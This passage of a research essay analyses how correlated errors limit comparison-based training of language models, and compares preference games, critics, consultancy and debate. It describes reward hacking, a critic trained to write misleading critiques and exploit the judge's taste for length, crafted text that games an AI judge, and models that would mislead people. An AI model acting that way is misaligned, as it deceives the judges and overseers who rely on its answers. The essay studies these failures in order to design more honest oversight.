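The first three benchmarks contain mathematics problems, and the other two are multiple-choice tests. If wrong answers were spread evenly over the wrong options, two wrong answers would match 33% of the time on GPQA Diamond and 11% on MMLU-Pro. Reasoning raised the actual match rate in all ten comparisons, though some of the estimates are imprecise. For example, the jump to 59% on AMC is based on very few problems.

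Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which most samples were wrong, from 37% to 14% on average. A policy that reasons before answering should therefore produce fewer pairs in which both responses are wrong, but the judge will see no contradiction in a larger share of those pairs.

How a policy's errors are distributed also affects how often a contradiction includes a correct answer. Suppose two wrong answers match 75% of the time. For the policy with concentrated errors, about 20% of all pairs contain the same wrong answer twice, 7% contain two conflicting wrong answers, and only 5.6% contain one right answer and one wrong one. More than half of the contradictions the judge sees would have no correct side, compared with about 5% for the policy with even errors.

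Errors that repeat across samples also seem to persist as models grow. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, sampled answers to trivia and science questions from nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They called an error *self-consistent* if 15 random samples and the model's most probable response all gave the same wrong answer. Larger models made about as many self-consistent errors as smaller ones, or slightly more, but far fewer errors of other kinds.

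If newer models follow this pattern, mixed pairs will disappear faster than mistakes do. Training would correct the errors that vary between samples, so a growing share of the remaining errors would appear in both responses. But Ding found that confident errors on AIME, where the answer can be any integer from 0 to 999, often had no single stable wrong answer. Self-consistent errors may therefore be less common on tasks with many plausible wrong answers.

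### Ways to get more varied pairs

One option is to raise the *temperature*, which controls how random the sampling is. At a temperature of 1, the software samples from the model's own probabilities. Higher temperatures make unlikely choices more common, because the software divides each choice's log-probability by the temperature and then converts the results back into probabilities that sum to 1.

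Suppose the policy chooses between one right and one wrong answer in a single step. On a prompt where the wrong answer has a probability of 95%, it is 19 times as likely as the right one. Raising the temperature to 2 reduces that ratio to √19, or about 4.4, and raises the chance of a mixed pair from 9.5% to 30%. Across all prompts, the share of mixed pairs for the policy with concentrated errors rises from 5.6% to 24%. Much of this increase comes from new mistakes on easy prompts, where the error rate rises from 2% to 12.5%.

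Temperature may help less in practice, because it acts on every word of a response and different chains of reasoning can still end in the same mistake. GPT-4.1's 89% agreement in Ding's data occurred even at a temperature of 1. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Wu and colleagues (2024), which found that changing the temperature or the prompt did not fix the sameness of a model's outputs. Wu and colleagues also found more sameness in models trained with RLHF, so comparison training may reduce the variety it depends on.

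Asking the model to work in different formats may be more useful. *Reactivating Test-Time Scaling for Plane Geometry Problem Solving* (2026) had one model solve geometry problems in four formats, including computer programs and written reasoning. When two formats both gave wrong answers, the answers matched 34% to 40% of the time. All four formats gave the same wrong answer on only 2.5% to 4.9% of the problems.

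Developers could also draw the second response from another source. If the two sources have error rates p and q on a prompt, the chance of a mixed pair is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Pairing a policy that is wrong 95% of the time with a source that is wrong 30% of the time would give mixed pairs 68% of the time, compared with 9.5% for two samples from the policy.

An earlier version of the same model can sometimes be such a source. In *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) saved eight checkpoints, or snapshots, of a model during training, then compared 64 samples spread over all eight with 64 from the last one. Using all eight raised the chance of finding at least one correct answer by 19, 13 and 4 percentage points on three sets of competition problems.

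Across six training runs, the final model also failed on 15% to 19% of the questions in OlympiadBench, a harder mathematics benchmark, that some earlier checkpoint had answered correctly. On GPQA Diamond, the range was 39% to 56%, but guessing probably inflates those figures, because a model that guessed among four options at eight checkpoints would be right at least once about 90% of the time.

Different models also share many errors, so taking the second response from another company's model would still leave some shared mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. The more accurate the models were, the more often their wrong answers matched. In a small test by Ding, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's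 Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 14 questions that both got wrong.

Different models also make similar errors in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini predicted the outcomes of 568 questions, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

Tan and colleagues found much less overlap. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that produced self-consistent errors in Qwen2.5-14B. This is compatible with the 60% figure because Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, whereas Tan and colleagues also included questions that Llama answered correctly or inconsistently. Tan and colleagues also used questions with open answers, so two wrong answers were less likely to match by chance.

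A second model can be useful for comparison even when a majority vote among models does worse than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and a majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. A judge comparing two responses can pick the correct answer even when most models get it wrong, as long as one of the two responses contains it and the judge can recognise it.

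Even models from different families can make the same error. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used four such models, and on 6 of 198 GPQA questions all four agreed on an answer that the benchmark marked as wrong. The paper counts four of these as true shared errors. It found none on 530 mathematics problems. In one physics problem, all four models made the same assumption about how to count the turns of an accelerating object and got 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536.

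Knowing which companies made two models is only a rough guide to whether their errors will differ. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) estimated how differently 38 models produce text by compressing their outputs together to measure how much they had in common. Pairs whose outputs had less in common also shared fewer errors on other tasks. On a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is the maximum, error overlap fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the most different. Differences in the meaning of the outputs did not show this trend.

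Responses from different models are likely to differ more in writing style than two samples from one policy. This is a drawback for training because the verdict can more easily depend on surface features.

### Debate between copies

Debate between copies of one model can also miss a shared error. Suppose the model is asked which planet has the shortest day and almost always answers Saturn, because it associates Saturn with fast rotation, although it can give Jupiter's day length correctly when asked. Two samples will probably both say Saturn. A copy assigned to attack that answer has a reason to check the other planets' day lengths, and may find that Jupiter's is shorter. But if the model has learned the wrong day length for Jupiter, the attacking copy won't find the error either.

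A test by Tan and colleagues suggests how often a model can recognise its own repeated errors. They gave each model a question and its own answer, asked whether the answer was true, and used the probability it assigned to "true" as a confidence score. They calculated how often a correct answer scored higher than a wrong one, where 50% is chance. Depending on the model and the questions, the figure was 67% to 85% for errors that varied between samples and 53% to 75% for repeated, or "self-consistent", errors.

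The models therefore had some ability to recognise errors that they made every time, but less than for other errors. A debater asked to search for the best objection might do better than a model asked for a quick true-or-false verdict. A debater from another model family might also help. When Tan and colleagues trained a classifier to detect self-consistent errors from the internal activations of Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 82.5% on the science questions. Adding the activations of Llama 3.1 70B raised this to 87.9%.

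Copies of a model that discuss a question without opposing each other may converge. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, debate among five copies reduced the spread of their estimates by 61% to 93% on four sets of questions. But if all five estimates are too high by a similar amount, bringing them closer together doesn't remove the error.

### Letting the model choose its answer

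Assigning opposite answers guarantees a contradiction, but it also forces one model to defend an answer it may have good reason to reject. In *Open consultancy*, Roger argues that an untrusted model should choose its own answer, as long as training rewards it for convincing the judge. If true answers are easier to defend, even a model that wants to mislead people would have to choose them to earn the reward. He calls the usual RLHF objective almost the same as open consultancy, because RLHF also rewards a model for responses the reward model likes.

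Roger uses c_c for how convincing the best case for the correct answer is, and c_i for how convincing the best case for the incorrect answer is. If the model knows both values, training leads it to the correct answer whenever c_c is greater than c_i. Standard consultancy, which assigns the side at random, can do better than chance only under the same condition.

He also describes a case in which open consultancy beats debate. Suppose true arguments are slightly more convincing on average, but the judge's reaction to any one argument is very noisy. In a debate, the judge compares two noisy impressions and picks the correct side little more than half the time. In open consultancy, the model chooses its own side and can't predict the noise, so it earns the most reward on average by always defending the truth.

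Suppose the correct and incorrect cases have an average convincingness of 0.1 and −0.1, each with a standard deviation of 1. The judge in a debate would then choose correctly about 56% of the time. Comparison training can also average out this noise. If judges choose the correct response in 56% of mixed pairs, the Bradley-Terry rule gives correct responses a lead of ln(56/44), or about 0.24 points.

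Roger's example assumes that placing two arguments side by side doesn't change how convincing each one is. Akbir Khan, a researcher who works on debate, rejects this assumption. He points out that he could write a plausible argument that √3 is rational and another that it is irrational. A judge who read either argument alone might accept it. A judge in a debate has to choose between them, and Khan thinks this comparison is much of the reason debate works.

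Khan also doubts that true arguments are more convincing to a non-expert who reads only one side. Where false arguments are more convincing, he prefers standard consultancy, because an untrustworthy model that chose its own side would mislead the judge every time. (His formula for this case has the inequality reversed.) Roger replies that people should identify questions on which the judge has no useful signal and avoid consulting the model about them. Roger accepts that open consultancy will probably work less well than debate for very capable systems, largely because arguments need to respond to each other, but he thinks it is an empirical question when this starts to matter.

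A same-policy pair resembles two open consultants whose cases the judge reads together. It can provide the comparison that Khan values only when the samples choose different answers. If the policy calls √3 rational 95% of the time, the judge will see both answers in 9.5% of pairs. In about 90% of pairs, both samples will argue that √3 is rational, and the judge will have to choose the better argument.

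Debate can avoid this problem and still let the model choose its answer. Another commenter on Roger's post suggests that the model should defend the answer it thinks most likely to win, while an opponent defends the next most likely. The two answers differ by design, so the judge always sees a disagreement, although both may be wrong. Roger agreed that this kind of debate training would have the benefits of open consultancy.

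In the "open debate" that Kenton and colleagues tested, the debaters also always take opposite sides, because one defends the model's own choice and the other defends the alternative. Kenton has since suggested a "fully open" version, which the team had not tried, where both debaters choose their answers and may choose the same one. If two copies of one model choose independently on a yes-or-no question, they will disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), the same as two samples in comparison training. When both choose the same wrong answer, each can still criticise the other's reasoning, but neither has an obvious reason to attack that answer.

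## What each response is rewarded for

Even when two responses disagree, the reward doesn't train the policy to point out flaws in either one. Suppose a response earns 1 point if the judge picks it and 0 if not. One response's gain is then the other's loss, as in debate. A debater can win by pointing out a flaw in its opponent's text, but the policy writes each response without seeing the other, so it can improve a response's chances only by making that response more appealing to the judge.

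In ordinary RLHF, responses are compared only to train the reward model, which then scores each response alone during reinforcement learning. Some newer methods instead reward a response during reinforcement learning for beating another sample. These methods are closer to debate, so they are a better test of whether comparison can create the same incentives as debate.

### When a single score decides the winner

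Under the Bradley-Terry rule, the chance that a response y beats its rival y′ rises with y's score r(y), whatever the rival's score is. The table shows this for three answers to the planet question. Suppose the reward model gives the correct answer, Jupiter, a score of 2.0 and a plain answer naming Saturn a score of 0.5, but has learned to give an assertive version of the Saturn answer 2.6.

| Response | Score | Wins against a rival scoring −1 | Wins against a rival scoring 1 | Wins against a rival scoring 4 |
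|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiter | 2.0 | 95% | 73% | 12% |
| Saturn, plain | 0.5 | 82% | 38% | 3% |
| Saturn, assertive | 2.6 | 97% | 83% | 20% |

The assertive Saturn answer does best against every rival, so it also does best against any mixture of rivals. A policy free to produce any response should therefore produce the highest-scoring one. An open consultant, who has no opponent, would choose the same response if its reward were the score itself.

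Under the Bradley-Terry rule, the rival response's reward, r(y′), does not depend on y. The policy therefore couldn't lower it by criticising y′, even if it read y′ before writing y. If a good criticism did make the judge think less of y′, the judge's preferences would no longer fit the rule.

The rival does matter slightly once developers add a penalty for moving too far from an earlier version of the policy. The usual penalty is a constant β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The best policy multiplies each response's earlier probability by exp(win rate / β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. With β = 0.05 and a rival scoring 1, this multiplies the odds of the assertive Saturn answer over the Jupiter answer by about 7.5. With a rival scoring −1, which both answers nearly always beat, the factor is only about 1.5. Training therefore favours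 the Saturn answer with either rival, but less strongly with the weaker one.

Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025) use this effect in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, where they reward a policy for its chance of beating a fixed reference answer. They argue that the policy then gains little from further optimisation on prompts where it already wins easily, and they expect this to reduce reward hacking, in which a policy exploits flaws in its reward. It may well, since in the table switching from Jupiter to assertive Saturn gains 10 percentage points against an evenly matched rival and only 2 against a weak one. But the reference answer doesn't respond to anything the policy writes, and the policy can't see it while writing.

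When a policy is restricted, the option with the highest average score may also not be the one most likely to win a comparison. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three responses that score 0, ln 2 and ln 9. The policy must produce the worst response exactly twice as often as the best one. Using only those two gives an average score of (ln 9)/3, or about 0.73, while always giving the middle response scores about 0.69. Yet the middle response beats that mixture in 50 of 99 comparisons. The margin is tiny, but it shows that maximising the average score is guaranteed to maximise the chance of winning only when the policy is unrestricted.

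### Subtracting the rival's score

A developer might try to make the two responses compete more strongly by rewarding y with the difference r(y) − r(y′), so that y gets a higher reward when y′ is worse. On average, this doesn't change what the policy learns.

Policy-gradient methods, a common way to train a policy on rewards, sample a response and then make it more or less likely according to its reward. The average update is:

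E[(r(y) − r(y′)) · ∇ log π(y)]

Here E is the average over samples, π(y) is the policy's probability of producing y, and ∇ log π(y) is the change in the policy's parameters that makes y more likely. The rival contributes only the term E[r(y′) · ∇ log π(y)]. Since the software draws the two responses independently, this term is a product of two averages:

E[r(y′)] · E[∇ log π(y)]

The second average is zero, because the probabilities of all responses always sum to 1:

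E[∇ log π(y)] = Σ π(y) · ∇π(y) / π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0

The rival's score therefore drops out, and the average update is the same as for the reward r(y) alone. (The derivation holds the rival fixed while it adjusts y. Without that step there would be nothing to learn, since the expected difference between two samples from one policy is always zero.)

For a numerical check, suppose the policy names Jupiter 25% of the time and Saturn 75%, with scores of 2.0 and 0.5, and training adjusts the log-odds of naming Jupiter. Then ∇ log π is 0.75 for Jupiter and −0.25 for Saturn. With the score alone as the reward, the average update is:

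0.25 × 2.0 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.5 × (−0.25) ≈ 0.28

With the difference as the reward, pairs that agree contribute nothing. The other pairs, with Jupiter as y or Saturn as y, each occur 18.75% of the time:

0.1875 × 1.5 × 0.75 + 0.1875 × (−1.5) × (−0.25) ≈ 0.28

Statisticians call this subtracted quantity a baseline, and it can still make training steadier. If the scores were 12.0 and 10.5, rewarding the score alone would give an update of 9.0 after each Jupiter response and −2.6 after each Saturn response, and these would average out to 0.28 only over many samples. With the difference as the reward, every update lies between 0 and about 1.1. For the same purpose, Munos and colleagues reward a response with its chance of being preferred minus a simpler baseline of 1/2, which leaves the expected update unchanged.

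The derivation depends on y′ being independent of y, and a critic that reads y first breaks that condition. The critic subtracts more from y's reward when y has a flaw it can expose, so the subtraction no longer averages out.

### When preferences go in a circle

One score per response can't describe every set of preferences. Munos and colleagues give an example in which three raters each rank three responses consistently:

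| Rater | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | A | B |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | A | B | C |

Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No scores can reproduce these preferences, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

Here the best response depends on what it is compared with. Suppose the policy produces A 60% of the time, and B and C 20% each. C wins 57% of comparisons against samples from that policy, A wins 50% and B wins 43%. If training then makes C the most common response, B becomes the best response, and once B is the most common, A becomes the best.

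A reward model trained on such comparisons can go out of date. Munos and colleagues prove that the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model reproduces each response's average win rate against the policy that supplied the pairs. In the example, it would score C highest, and would still do so after the policy had learned to produce C and B had become the better choice.

Munos and colleagues therefore propose *Nash learning from human feedback*. They replace the reward model with a *preference model*, which reads both responses and estimates the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′. Training then looks for the policy π* that does best against its most difficult opponent:

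π* = arg max over π of [min over π′ of P(π beats π′)]

If both players use π*, neither can gain by switching to another policy, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Because the game is symmetric, π* wins at least half the time against every opponent. In the example, π* produces A, B and C a third of the time each, like the equilibrium strategy in rock-paper-scissors.

The advantage of this approach is clearest when people have different tastes. In another cyclic example from Munos and colleagues, three responses are each supported by a different group, and the groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population. A policy that maximises a Bradley-Terry reward gives one response every time, while the equilibrium policy gives two of the responses 35% of the time each and the third 30%.

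With a KL penalty, the game has exactly one equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies it as a quantal response equilibrium, a standard model in which players choose better options more often but don't always choose the best one.

### How self-play methods choose the rival

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, have the policy play against its own version from the previous round. The policy generates responses, a small preference model with 0.4 billion parameters compares them, and training makes the winners more likely. In the idealised version, each response's new probability is proportional to:

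old probability × exp(η × win rate against the old policy)

Here η controls the step size. With η = 3, the policy that produced A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each would move to about 60% A, 16% B and 24% C. C gains the most because it beats the common response, A. As C becomes more common, B starts to gain. The policy can keep cycling this way, so the usual guarantee is that the average policy over all rounds approaches the equilibrium.

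Munos and colleagues designed a method whose latest policy also approaches the equilibrium of the penalised game. The policy is trained against a blend of its current and initial versions. They tried several blends on a summarisation task, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as the final judge. A policy trained against a blend weighted towards the current version beat one trained purely against itself in 59% of comparisons. A policy trained only against the initial model lost to an ordinary RLHF policy 85% of the time, possibly because the initial model was too easy to beat, which would have weakened the training signal. Munos and colleagues didn't tune each method separately, and they caution against using the results to rank the methods.

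In practice, some of these methods return to single scores. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) targets the equilibrium of the preference game, and its exact version rewards a response with its expected win rate against the current policy's own samples. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the practical version in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*. For each prompt, the policy generates several responses and a stronger model adds one more. Another model rates each response, and training uses only pairs with clearly different ratings. Tsai and colleagues note that this procedure lacks the exact version's mathematical guarantees. Ratings also can't form a cycle, so they can't represent the circular preferences that motivated the method.

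Their results also suggest that more samples from the same policy add little. On a benchmark where GPT-4o chose between the trained model's responses and its own, increasing the number of samples per prompt from 1 to 7 changed the win rate by at most 2.1 percentage points. Removing the stronger model's responses lowered it by 6 to 10 points. The evidence is limited because each result comes from a single training run and GPT-4o also supplied the stronger responses and the ratings.

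In all of these methods, the rival affects a response only through what the policy usually writes. Neither player can react to the particular text the other has just written.

### The equilibrium keeps the judge's errors

The preference game rewards each response according to the judge's preferences, so correctness matters only if it affects those preferences. If the judge prefers some wrong answer to each other response more than half the time, the equilibrium is to always give that answer.

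A judge doesn't have to be that bad for errors to survive. Suppose the policy can answer the planet question in three ways:

- **Plain Jupiter** names Jupiter and gives its day length.
- **Saturn** names Saturn and describes its equatorial bulge.
- **Jupiter with rebuttal** also explains why the bulge doesn't settle the question.

The judge prefers the Saturn answer to the Jupiter answer without a rebuttal 60% of the time, because the explanation about the bulge sounds convincing. It prefers the Jupiter answer with a rebuttal to the Saturn answer 80% of the time, because the rebuttal shows what is wrong with that explanation. Between the two Jupiter answers, it chooses the one without a rebuttal 55% of the time because that one is shorter.

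These preferences form a cycle. At equilibrium, the policy gives plain Jupiter 67% of the time, Jupiter with rebuttal 22% and Saturn 11%. Saturn never disappears because when Saturn is rare, the rebuttal is no longer worth its length, and Saturn beats Jupiter without the rebuttal.

Real judges can make much larger errors. Tsai and colleagues cite Zheng and colleagues (2025), who built a "null model" that answered every prompt with the same specially crafted text. It had an 86.5% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that uses a language model to compare responses. A policy trained to win comparisons under such a judge could learn to produce the same kind of text.

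Munos and colleagues mention that working directly with preferences may help avoid reward hacking. This is plausible for errors that arise when developers compress preferences into scores, but working directly with preferences can't help when the preferences are wrong.

Irving and colleagues' argument that debate favours honesty doesn't apply to this equilibrium, because the argument depends on refutation and players in the preference game can't refute each other.

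### A critic that reads the answer

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, study a simple game that does allow refutation. (RLAIF is RLHF with an AI model as the judge.) One player, Alice, solves a mathematics problem. The other, Bob, reads her solution and writes a critique. A weaker model then acts as the judge, voting eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob gets the rest. If six votes go to Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25.

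One policy plays both roles, and the payoffs add up to 1, as they do in a same-policy pair. But Bob doesn't offer a solution of his own, so he can earn more only by finding something in Alice's text that will turn the judge against it.

The effect on Alice depends on how criticism changes the judge's verdicts. Suppose she can give either a sound answer or a slick but wrong one, and the judge accepts them with these probabilities:

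| What the judge reads | Sound answer | Slick wrong answer | Answer that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 0.7 | 0.8 | Wrong |
| The answer and an honest critique | 0.6 | 0.3 | Sound |
| The answer and a misleading critique | 0.2 | 0.3 | Wrong |

Without a critic, Alice earns 0.1 more reward on average for the wrong answer than for the sound one. Honest criticism lowers the reward for the sound answer a little and for the wrong answer a lot, so the sound answer now earns 0.3 more. Misleading criticism lowers both rewards by 0.5, so the wrong answer still earns 0.1 more.

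Showing the judge both answers side by side, with no criticism of either, may not help. If the judge's log-odds of accepting each answer act as Bradley-Terry scores, the judge will prefer the wrong answer in about 63% of pairs. The judge might notice that the answers contradict each other and check the facts, which could lower that figure, but neither answer points out the flaw in the wrong one.

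Write a(s) and a(w) for the judge's chances of accepting the sound and the wrong answer without criticism, and d(s) and d(w) for the amounts by which criticism lowers them. Training favours the sound answer when:

d(w) − d(s) > a(w) − a(s)

For the sound answer to win, criticism has to lower the wrong answer's score more than the sound one's, by a margin larger than the wrong answer's original lead, which is 0.1 in the example. The difference between the two drops is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 with honest criticism and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 with misleading criticism. Criticism that lowers both scores equally doesn't change which answer wins, even if all of it is true.

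Bob also chooses which critique to write. Against the sound answer, an honest critique earns him 0.4 and a misleading one 0.8, so training pushes him towards the misleading one. Against the wrong answer, both earn him 0.7. A critic that maximises its reward will therefore produce the last row of the table. If a(x, c) is the judge's chance of accepting answer x after reading critique c, the condition for a skilled critic is:

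min over c of a(s, c) > min over c of a(w, c)

In words, after each answer has faced the most damaging attack possible, the sound one must still be more convincing than the wrong one. This is a version of Irving and colleagues' claim about lies, applied to one judge and two answers. Whether it holds depends on the judge, and rewarding the critic for rejections doesn't make it true.

In their 2026 experiments, Kenton and colleagues told Bob either to confirm correct solutions and criticise only important flaws, or to make the strongest case against Alice. Both versions of Bob were rewarded in the same way, so an instruction to be honest competes with a reward for getting correct solutions rejected. In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob soon won on almost all prompts by exploiting the judge's preference for long critiques. When that happens, both of Alice's options receive almost no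 reward, so she has little to learn from.

One remedy is to let Alice answer the critique before the judge votes. Kenton and colleagues also tested this version, with both of her turns receiving the same reward. In the example, suppose her reply raises the sound answer to at least 0.65 whatever Bob has written, while the wrong answer can't get above 0.35. Training then favours the sound answer even if Bob is as misleading as he can be. But Alice could just as well use her reply to cleverly defend the wrong answer, so the same condition has to hold again with one more turn.

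### Answering rivals in advance

A policy could also learn to rebut objections before anyone raises them, as in the Jupiter answer that includes a rebuttal. Human writers do the same when they begin a sentence with "Some people think". The competing response is another sample from the same policy, so its arguments will usually be familiar and easier to anticipate. If this worked well enough, comparison training would produce much of the useful content of a debate without a second turn.

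The planet example shows that comparison can reward such rebuttals. Against Saturn, adding the rebuttal raises the Jupiter answer's chance of winning from 40% to 80%. Against either Jupiter answer, it costs 5 percentage points. If a share q of rivals name Saturn, the rebuttal is worth including when:

0.4q > 0.05(1 − q)

The policy does better by including the rebuttal only when more than one rival in nine names Saturn. An error that appears in one response out of a thousand would almost never justify a rebuttal in the other 999. A critic reading that one response would see the error and could devote its whole critique to it.

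A single response would also have to be much longer than a debate to cover every possible objection. Suppose an opponent can raise any of ten objections to an answer, and any of ten further objections to each reply. A debate with two objections and two replies takes five statements, including the opening answer. A response that covered every possibility would need 221: the answer, 10 objections with 10 replies, and 100 further objections with 100 replies. Irving and colleagues make this point with a tree of arguments. A debate follows a single path through the tree, and if strong opponents choose the path, the result is evidence about the whole tree.

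A policy that writes the objections to its own answer can also choose easy ones. The assertive Saturn answer might include "Some people name Jupiter because it is the largest planet, but size doesn't determine the length of a day." This correctly answers a bad argument and makes the wrong answer look more carefully considered. The policy isn't rewarded for adding that Jupiter's day is shorter than Saturn's. In a debate, the opponent chooses the objection and would be rewarded for raising that fact.

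### What replies add in theory

Irving and colleagues' comparison with computational complexity makes the difference precise. H, the program that stands in for the human judge, runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. Each protocol then corresponds to a class of yes-or-no questions:

| Protocol | H answers "yes" correctly if | Class |
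|---|---|---|
| H works alone | H accepts the question | P |
| One speaker | There is a text x that H accepts | NP |
| One speaker and one reply | There is an x that H accepts after every possible reply y | Σ₂P |
| A number of turns that grows polynomially | There is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂, and so on | PSPACE |

Σ₂P is the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes in which each level adds one more turn. Most computer scientists believe that each class in the table contains questions that the one above it doesn't, though no one has proved it.

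When one speaker writes the objections and rebuttals into a single text, the setup can still only decide problems in NP. The speaker chooses both the answer x and the objection y, so the question is whether some pair makes H accept. Only an opponent has a reason to look for an objection that defeats the answer.

Irving and colleagues don't say which complexity class corresponds to two responses written without seeing each other. If both argue for the same answer, a single speaker could have written them as one text, so the pair doesn't extend the class beyond NP. If they have to take opposite sides, as in double consultancy, the setup resembles symmetric alternation in complexity theory. The class for symmetric alternation contains NP and lies within Σ₂P, so in theory an opposing text can help the judge even without a reply.

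An example from Irving and colleagues shows what many replies can do. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below one million, and the correct answer is 78,498. The judge can add numbers and test whether a single number is prime, but can't do the whole count. If two samples give 78,498 and 78,500, the judge knows that at least one is wrong but has no practical way to tell which.

In a debate, Alice claims 78,500 and must say how many of those primes lie below 500,000 and how many above. Her two figures must add up to 78,500, so at least one is false, and Bob picks a false one. Alice then splits that figure's range in half and does the same again. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. If Alice had started with 78,498 and answered honestly throughout, Bob would have had no false figure to pick.

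This works only under strong assumptions. The judge must make no mistakes on the small questions it checks, and Irving and colleagues' proof lets the designer choose a judge to suit the problem. The debaters must have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Bob must also know which half contains the error, and in practice he might not, particularly if he is a copy of Alice. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), which develops a formal model of debate, calls the analogy promising and in need of further attention.

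Replies can also help a dishonest player. Irving and colleagues tested this with a game in which an honest and a dishonest program took turns revealing six pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier acting as judge. The honest program won 88.9% of the time when the dishonest one had to commit to one false digit at the start, but only 74.4% when the dishonest one could push the classifier towards any wrong digit as the game developed. In a same-policy pair, the policy can't adapt a wrong answer in this way, because it writes that answer without seeing the correct one.

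## Experiments that separate two-sided evidence from rebuttal

Most experiments on debate compare it with consultancy, but the two differ in several ways at once. In a debate, the judge hears a case for each answer, reads the cases together and sees each side reply to the other. A same-policy pair has no replies, so how well it can stand in for a debate depends on how much of debate's advantage comes from the replies.

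### Debate against consultancy

Michael and colleagues ran 154 debates and 96 consultancies with human experts. Judges chose the correct answer in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies (p = 0.04). Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies.

Consultants who had to defend the wrong answer persuaded the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a mistake, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. An opponent arguing for the other answer could often have supplied that evidence without rebutting anything.

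Some of the judges' mistakes suggest that replies matter too. In 25% of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater could respond to the other. This figure covers only the mistakes, so it doesn't show that another round would have changed the verdict.

When GPT-4 replaced the experts, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, which is not a significant difference. GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges of its consultancies were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the correct one. It was also poor at responding to its opponent's arguments, for which judges gave it an average of 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.5 for human debaters.

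In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) made models more persuasive by having them write up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one another model rated highest. With GPT-4 Turbo as the expert, human judges were right 88% of the time in debate and 78% in consultancy. Language model judges were right 76% of the time in debate and 54% in consultancy. The judge became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did.

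The 54% is partly due to the judge agreeing too easily. Arnesen, Rein and Michael point out in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that it agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. A judge that always agreed would be right 50% of the time, because the consultant defends the wrong answer in half the sessions. Such a judge would benefit from reading both cases even if neither side replied to the other, since it can't agree with both.

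In 2024, Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. When the models were assigned answers to defend, debate still did better than consultancy, but it helped less on these tasks than on reading questions where the text was hidden from the judge. When the models could choose their answers, judges accepted a wrong answer less often in debate than in consultancy. Khan's and Kenton's teams both found that judges were about as accurate after one round of debate as after several.

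### Adding one element at a time

Arnesen and colleagues tested two protocols that fall between consultancy and debate. They used the same kind of reading questions as Michael and colleagues, and the judge saw only the parts of the story the debaters quoted.

The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on verdicts from earlier experiments. Before this training, it was overconfident and agreed with consultants 72% of the time, which would have made consultancy too easy to beat. Afterwards it was well calibrated, so when it reported 70% confidence, it was right about 70% of the time.

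Arnesen and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, to debate. It first learned from transcripts of human and GPT-4 debates. It then wrote two speeches for the same side at each turn, and the debate continued separately from each one. Training favoured the speech that left the judge more confident in that side, and never used the correct answer. The researchers trained a consultant in the same way but without an opponent.

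The two speeches come from the same policy, so debate training can itself use same-policy pairs. But in debate, the judge rules on each speech together with what the opponent has written.

The table gives the judge's accuracy on 433 test questions, averaged over versions of each model saved at different points in training. The same consultant supplied the cases in all three forms of consultancy.

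| Protocol | What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One case, for an assigned answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A case for each answer, read separately | 72% |
| Double consultancy | A case for each answer, read together | 75% |
| Debate | A case for each answer, followed by replies | 77% |

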